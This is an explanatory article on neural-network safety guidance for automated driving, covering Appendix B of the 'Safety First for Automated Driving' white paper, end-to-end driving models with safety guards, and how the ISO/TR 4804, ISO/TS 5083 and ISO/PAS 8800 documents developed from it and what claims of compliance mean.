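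Later work gives this advice some support. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports 48% fewer catastrophic failures on NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving plans, with a combination of safety-related training losses and safety guidance at run time. The result does not show how much each measure contributed.

When the detector fails on validation images, the appendix advises adding more examples of that failure to the training data. The validation images are then a poor measure of how the network handles new cases, which is one reason to keep the test set independent. Even an independent test set becomes less reliable if engineers keep adjusting the detector in response to the test results, so they need fresh test data from time to time.

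Developers usually compress the finished network to fit the car's computer, for example by removing less important weights or storing weights with fewer digits. Wood and colleagues warn that this can considerably affect robustness. Test results for the full-sized network are therefore weak evidence about the compressed version that customers will use. Developers should document any transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained for another task or sensor, because it can harm safety.

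After release, the detector meets things that were not in its data. The appendix identifies four weaknesses to monitor:

- A network cannot recognise that an object is of a kind it has never encountered.
- It tends to be confident even in unclear situations, because its training labels were all certain.
- It may rely on features that have no meaningful connection with the object.
- Its performance may change when the input differs even slightly from the training data.

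Suppose electric scooters become common in a city after the developers have collected their data there. Input monitoring might detect the new shapes, and the company could then collect examples, retrain the detector and validate it again, restricting the ODD in the meantime. But data from real traffic is unlabeled, so a missed scooter rider may go unrecorded unless another sensor detects the rider or someone reports a near miss. A low count of recorded failures could therefore reflect poor monitoring rather than a good detector.

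### The assumptions behind the process

Appendix B covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the desired answer. Wood and colleagues chose this method because it was the most common in automated driving. Supervised learning suits detectors well because people can usually agree on, for example, whether an image contains a pedestrian.

A driving situation rarely has only one right plan. A network can learn from what a human driver did, but another driver might have braked earlier or given a cyclist more room. Small errors also accumulate. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a system that drifts from the human example enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it may make further errors. Comparing its plans with recorded drives gives only limited evidence of safety, because the recording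 does not respond to the system's actions. A fixed test set therefore gives much weaker evidence for a planner than for a detector.

The process also assumes that the network stays fixed between updates. Retraining produces a new software version, which the developer validates before release. If a network kept learning in each customer's car, the test reports would become out of date. Nolte and colleagues consider such systems an additional category of challenges and exclude them from their analysis. The assumption limits developers little, since they can still learn from the fleet's data and release the result as an update.

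The third assumption, now the most outdated of the three, is that the network is one component in a modular system. The appendix recommends this arrangement for clarity and excludes end-to-end networks, which it defines as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into control commands.

### When one network goes from sensors to a driving plan

End-to-end designs address a weakness of modular ones. Guan and colleagues point out that developers of modular systems may tune a detector for scores that are only weakly related to good planning. For example, a detector could raise its average score by finding more of the distant people on the pavement while still missing the few people who matter to the car's next move. Developers of an end-to-end system train perception and planning together for the final driving task.

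Many of these systems still have internal structure. UniAD, an influential example, includes detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around planning. Developers can therefore still label pedestrians and check whether the system detects them. These checks are weaker evidence about the plan, because the planning part of the network may not use a correct detection and may still respond to a pedestrian whom the system failed to box.

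Observers still work fairly well with end-to-end driving models. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) connects a separate safety layer to one such model, TransFuser++. The layer can monitor the model's obstacle detections, lane estimates and control commands, even though the model was not designed for modular use. *Argus* (2025) adds a hazard monitor and a gate that checks whether a planned path is safe. This resembles the appendix's doer/checker design, with the whole driving network as the doer.

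*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places five rules between the network and the car's controls. Each rule comes from an established model of safe distances or vehicle motion and limits throttle, brake or steering. The guard needs no retraining and works with any end-to-end model that makes its information about the scene available. But a guard that relies on the network's own perception cannot apply a safe-distance rule to a pedestrian the network has missed. Independent sensors for the guard would address this, at extra cost.

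Another approach is to prove limits on the network's behaviour. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies formal verification to end-to-end steering in poor visibility. Verification calculates a bound on the network's output for every input in a defined range, whereas testing covers only particular images. This could cover some of the conditions between two tested levels of fog, but how well it does so depends on how closely the mathematical description of fog matches real fog.

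Much of Appendix B still applies to end-to-end driving, including its guidance on data, documentation of training, observers and monitoring after release. But developers can no longer set a requirement for the detector and treat meeting it as clear evidence about the next stage. If a single network does most of the driving, most of the driving task has to be tested as a whole. This makes the white paper's test strategy harder to follow, because testing parts separately was one of its ways of avoiding enormous test distances.

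### Do the documents show that the network is safe?

A team could produce all 22 artefacts for a dangerous detector. It might set the required detection rate too low, record that the detector meets that rate and file the report correctly. Some artefacts, such as the random seeds used in training, let others reproduce a result but don't show whether it is good.

Wood and colleagues give the artefacts a more limited role, as material for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. An assessor can see from a data specification that nobody collected images of wheelchair users, a gap that a high average score would hide. A test result also means little without a record of the data behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies the safety-case approach to models that combine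 vision, language and driving actions.

A safety case needs a reason to believe that a certain detection rate makes the car safe enough, but the appendix does not give one. It advises care in translating safety goals into measures, without providing a method. Six years later, Nolte and colleagues still described the link between a network's performance and the safety of the whole vehicle as a subject for research.

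Their hypothetical example shows what such a link might look like. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The analysis starts with the car's behaviour, which is to follow its lane too fast to stop in time. The designers had failed to specify that hidden areas could contain people. The analysis therefore derives a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

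An assessor can now trace the requirement back to a possible collision. Measuring the detector alone is not enough. A detector that found every visible pedestrian would score 100%, but the car could still hit this one because the safe response is to slow down before anyone appears. The analysis does not establish how many examples the data must contain or how reliably the network must recognise hidden areas.

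The objection is therefore right that the artefacts do not prove safety, but they are still worth requiring because an outsider could hardly challenge a developer's claim without them. They let an outsider notice that wheelchair users are missing and ask why 99% is enough, though answering that question requires an analysis of the whole car.

### From Appendix B to ISO/PAS 8800

ISO carried the guidance into its 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 4804, with few visible changes. Annex B is about 12 pages long, and its headings match the four steps of the white paper's appendix almost one for one. The report also kept the entry on machine learning in the list of testing challenges.

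The 2025 successor, ISO/TS 5083, has a 17-page Annex B called "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems". ISO lists further considerations of AI safety among the main changes from the earlier report. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need safety artefacts and validation, so this part of the white paper's approach has lasted.

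The detailed guidance is now in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in any safety-related vehicle function, including those unrelated to automated driving, such as engine control. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. A developer of a pedestrian detector would therefore use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI work and Annex B to fit that work into an automated car's development.

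ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. In the ISO 26262 development cycle, engineers divide the safety requirements for a function among the parts that deliver it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they also allocate requirements to the AI system, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. Developers can derive more detailed requirements from the range of expected inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). For instance, if vehicles on the road have trouble detecting scooter riders, developers can add a requirement for the detector that addresses the problem.

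Many topics from the white paper's appendix reappear in more depth. Chapters cover data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation, and the 2024 draft lists sections on shifts in the data, transfer learning, confidence and saliency maps. ISO also added an example of a complete assurance argument for supervised learning, which the white paper lacked. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) states that developers must now generate artificial edge cases to look for gaps in the data and the model. The white paper suggested using artificial inputs to add rare cases to the data and to find the limits of a perception system, but it did not require them.

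The longer document still does not set a minimum performance level for a pedestrian detector. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. Instead, it asks each project for its own assurance argument. This is reasonable for a document that has to cover engine controllers as well as robotaxis, but it leaves the developer and whoever assesses the argument to make the hardest judgement, which is how good is good enough.

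An end-to-end driving network can now fall within scope, because ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions and its definition of an AI system includes any item or element that uses an AI model. Vehicle-level hazard analysis remains outside the document's scope, and ISO refers developers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083 for it. Nolte and colleagues criticise this division because ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the results of that analysis without showing how to turn them into requirements for the network.

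## Adoption as ISO/TR 4804 and replacement by ISO/TS 5083

The companies behind "Safety First for Automated Driving" hoped it would lead to a global standard. In presentation slides, Wood and colleagues argued that common technical foundations could speed up work on a "unified legal framework". ISO has since published two documents developed from the white paper, but neither is a full International Standard.

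### What each type of ISO document commits its users to

Following an ISO document is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The types of ISO document differ in what they may contain, so what a company means when it claims to follow one depends on the document's type.

An International Standard can set requirements, and a company that claims to conform to it must meet those that apply. A technical specification can also set requirements. ISO publishes one when the subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard is not yet possible, so that people can use the text and send feedback. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements.

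Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the joint rulebook of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, technical reports may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A committee can approve a technical report by a simple majority of the national standards bodies voting, but a technical specification needs two thirds. Converting a specification into an International Standard takes another two-thirds vote. The rules also allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided none conflicts with an International Standard.

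### From the first application to the current revision

The companies applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September 2019, nine weeks after publishing the white paper. They held the first workshop on the new version that November, and ISO published ISO/TR 4804 in early December 2020.

ISO registered the project for the report's replacement, ISO/TS 5083, on 11 December 2020, little more than a week after the report was published. It formally marked the report for revision 17 months later, on 11 May 2022. The report was therefore a stopgap from the start, which is consistent with the low threshold for publishing a technical report.

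ISO released a draft of ISO/TS 5083 in November 2024 and published the final text at the end of April 2025. According to its foreword, the specification "cancels and replaces" ISO/TR 4804. Some online shops still show the old report as published, but ISO lists it as withdrawn.

On 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing ISO/TS 5083, ISO marked it for revision and registered a new project, ISO/AWI TS 5083 ("AWI" stands for "approved work item"). ISO lists the planned document as another technical specification, so the project is not due to produce an International Standard.

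The new project has the same scope text as the current edition, including the vehicles and systems it excludes. The matching text is weak evidence that the content will stay the same, because ISO rewrote the first edition's scope during drafting, changing it from guidance on "the steps for developing and validating" an automated vehicle to guidance on "achieving and demonstrating safety". The first edition took more than four years, so a revision at the same pace would appear in 2030.

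### What ISO kept from the white paper

The white paper is free to read in full, but ISO sells its two documents and offers free previews containing only their contents pages, forewords, scopes and some definitions. The comparisons below are based on these previews, which show how ISO organised each text and defined some of its terms, but not how demanding the requirements are.

ISO/TR 4804 follows the white paper almost chapter by chapter. It covers the safety vision, then the capabilities, the elements that deliver them and a generic architecture, and then testing, including the same five challenges. The first annex still contains the development examples, and the second still contains the guidance on neural networks. ISO also kept the title of the central chapter, "Systematically developing dependability to support safety by design".

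The most visible addition is cybersecurity, which ISO put in the title and in the name of the principles. ISO also added a 12-page list of proposed standards. The introduction presents the report as a supplement to existing standards, so the list helps developers see which other documents apply.

ISO replaced the white paper's section on legal frameworks with one on applying related safety standards. In the copy of the white paper that BMW Group published, the legal section opens the part on deriving capabilities. Leaving law out of an international document makes sense because national rules differ and change. But a car can have every capability in ISO/TR 4804 and still be illegal to use in a particular country, so developers have to do the legal analysis separately.

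ISO also refined the vocabulary for failures. For a fail-operational system, which keeps working fully despite a fault, ISO adds that safety may require prompt maintenance or a limit on how long the system runs with the fault. For example, if one of a car's two steering controllers fails, the other can still steer perfectly, but the car should not keep driving like this for weeks because another failure could leave it without steering.

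### What changed in ISO/TS 5083

The 2025 specification is a much bigger departure from the white paper.

| | White paper | ISO/TR 4804 | ISO/TS 5083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2019 | December 2020 | April 2025 |
| Type | Company publication | Technical report | Technical specification |
| Length | 157 pages | 111 pages | 158 pages |
| Formal requirements | None | None | For nine activities |
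| Operation after release | Part of the testing chapter | Part of the testing chapter | Separate chapter |
| Status | Free to read | Withdrawn in 2025 | Current; revision began in December 2025 |

ISO now separates what developers have to achieve from examples of how to achieve it. ISO/TS 5083 covers nine activities, from defining the automated driving feature to operating the vehicle after release. Each has objectives, requirements and recommendations, and most also have example solutions. Four annexes of examples fill 79 pages, about twice the length of the main text.

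The white paper's capabilities and elements were the framework for all of ISO/TR 4804. In ISO/TS 5083 they appear in the headings of example solutions, so a developer who reaches the objectives another way should be able to meet the requirements. That fits the companies' own description of their framework as non-binding.

The specification also organises evidence around a layered safety case, in which a broad claim rests on narrower ones that each need their own evidence. For example, the claim that a robotaxi is safe in one city might depend on the car detecting pedestrians at night and on staff reaching a stalled car quickly. If the company replaces a camera, engineers can see that they must recheck the claim about pedestrians but not the claim about staff.

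The second of those claims concerns people rather than the car's software, and ISO now devotes much more space to such matters. A large part of the design chapter deals with what lies outside the ADS, such as training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. A separate part of the chapter covers checking these measures. If a driverless car stops across the entrance to a fire station, it may be behaving as designed, but the outcome still depends on whether the firefighters know how to move it and whether anyone at the company answers the phone.

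ISO/TS 5083 has a separate chapter on activities after release. ISO/TR 4804 covered updates, cybersecurity monitoring and continuous monitoring as part of testing. The new chapter adds headings for inspection, maintenance and repair, and for managing crashes and incidents. Inspection, maintenance and repair matter because a sensor that passed every test can go out of alignment when a garage replaces a bumper.

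The scope of ISO/TS 5083 explicitly includes trucks and buses and excludes motorcycles and mopeds, whereas the scope of ISO/TR 4804 mentioned only vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 features. One of the new examples is a Level 4 service that carries goods between transport hubs. The specification still outlines cybersecurity but no longer includes it in the title. A likely reason is that the dedicated standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has been complete since 2021.

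#### A narrower minimal risk condition

The definitions of a minimal risk condition in the white paper and ISO/TR 4804 do not require the vehicle to stop. In 2025, ISO/TS 5083 narrowed the definition to a "stable, stopped condition".

Under the new definition, a Highway Pilot that slows to 80 km/h because of a dirty sensor has not reached a minimal risk condition. The definition does not forbid the car to keep driving at that speed, which may be much safer than stopping on a motorway, but the developer can no longer describe this as the safe end point. The change seems an improvement, because a car moving with a weakened sensor still depends on its remaining equipment. However, engineers who use both documents now have to check which meaning a colleague has in mind.

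#### The exemption for existing systems

ISO exempts any ADS, or related element, that was in operation or under development before ISO/TS 5083 was published. Cars take years to develop, so a model that goes on sale in 2028 could be exempt if work on it began in 2024. It would be unreasonable to expect companies to redo years of finished design work, but the exemption also covers systems already on the road, which are the ones that could hurt someone now.

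The exemption is also hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. A robotaxi service from 2024 might have new sensors, a new neural network and a larger ODD by 2027. At some point it becomes a new system for safety purposes, but the scope does not specify when. Under a strict reading, each major new element would count as a separate development, and only the old parts would be exempt. A company that reads the exemption more broadly could keep its whole fleet outside the specification for many years.

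### What a claim of compliance means

A company's claim that its robotaxi "complies with ISO/TR 4804" provides no assurance. Complying normally means meeting requirements, and a technical report has none, so no test result could show that the robotaxi falls short.

The company may still have done useful work, such as comparing its design with the report's capabilities and planning tests for all five challenges. It could more accurately say that it used the report, and identify which parts it followed and where it departed from them. A customer could then ask, for example, why the robotaxi has no degraded mode. The report was withdrawn in April 2025, so the customer could now also ask why the company relies on it.

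A claim to comply with ISO/TS 5083 is more substantial because an assessor can check the company's work against its requirements. For instance, a company that had never decided how much risk was acceptable would have trouble with the part on risk acceptance criteria.

Judging by the headings, ISO offers particular criteria as example solutions, so one company could aim to match the average human driver and another to have a tenth as many crashes. Both might comply, but their cars would not be equally safe. A buyer therefore needs to see the criterion as well as the claim of compliance.

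A company that complies with ISO/TS 5083 does not necessarily comply with ISO 26262 or the other safety standards. ISO documents list as "normative references" any outside texts whose content forms part of their requirements, and ISO/TS 5083 lists none. It explains how to apply related standards, but a company should claim compliance with each one separately.

ISO defines a safety case as an argument about a given feature in a given environment, so the claim also has to name both. A sound case for a robotaxi on city streets in Arizona would not cover the same car on a snowy motorway, and readers could infer very little from it about the company's other products.

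### Who has used the documents

The clearest documented use of the white paper is in SAE J3206, a 2021 report that sets out harmonised safety principles for automated driving. SAE lists "Safety First for Automated Driving" among nine sources, which also include US government guidance, two UN documents, a RAND report on measuring safety, and a formal safety model from Intel, one of the eleven companies behind the white paper. J3206 shows that the principles reached other experts, but not that anyone used them to build a safer car. It sets no requirements or thresholds.

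BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is a British edition of ISO/TS 5083 with identical text. It makes the specification easier to find and cite in the UK, but does not oblige anyone to use it. The German standards body DIN lists ISO/TS 5083 as a "pre-standard", which is a fair description of its status.

In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, Ward goes further and calls the specification the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. Ward works for HORIBA MIRA, a consultancy that led the British delegation in the working group and sells training and audits based on the specification. The firm knows the text well, but it also gains if companies regard the specification as essential.

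Ward also expects ISO/TS 5083 to help regulators assess vehicles under UN Regulations 157 and 171. The specification is for Levels 3 and 4, so it fits Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver must keep watching the road. A regulator could use some of the specification's methods for those systems, although it was not written for them. Ward describes both as possible uses and does not name a regulator that has adopted the specification.

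### Should companies write the first draft?

Eleven companies that sell cars, parts or software wrote the white paper on which the ISO guidance is based. They had good reason to write it, because existing standards left gaps and most of the people who knew how automated driving systems failed worked for the firms building them. The companies also published the paper free of charge, so outsiders could criticise it, as Coq did within a week.

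ISO's process required national bodies to approve both documents, and Ward describes the specification as the product of work by car makers, suppliers and regulatory bodies. ISO's changes support the view that the companies did not control the outcome. ISO moved their capabilities into example solutions, reversed their wider definition of a minimal risk condition and added duties for the organisations that run the vehicles.

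However, whoever writes the first draft decides which questions everyone else discusses. ISO/TR 4804 closely matches the white paper, which shows how much of a draft can remain after its first round of review. Companies also have an incentive to prefer requirements that they already meet. This matters even for voluntary documents, because a court may later ask whether a manufacturer followed recognised good practice. SAE explicitly left liability out of J3206, but a manufacturer's lawyers could still cite a document like it.

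None of the eleven organisations that wrote the white paper represented people who bear the risks of automated vehicles without buying one. A cyclists' association might have asked for a limit on harm to cyclists, which the white paper's goal lacks. Public scrutiny has also become more expensive. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the specification, which is trivial for a car maker but enough to deter a local campaigner who wants to check one paragraph.

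The objection is weaker for engineering questions than for questions about acceptable risk. A supplier's engineers are well placed to judge whether a backup steering system needs its own power supply, and other engineers can check their reasoning. Engineering can't determine how much danger a cyclist should accept from somebody else's robotaxi, and a developer has a financial interest in the answer. A regulator could use ISO's methods for the engineering and set the acceptable level of risk itself.
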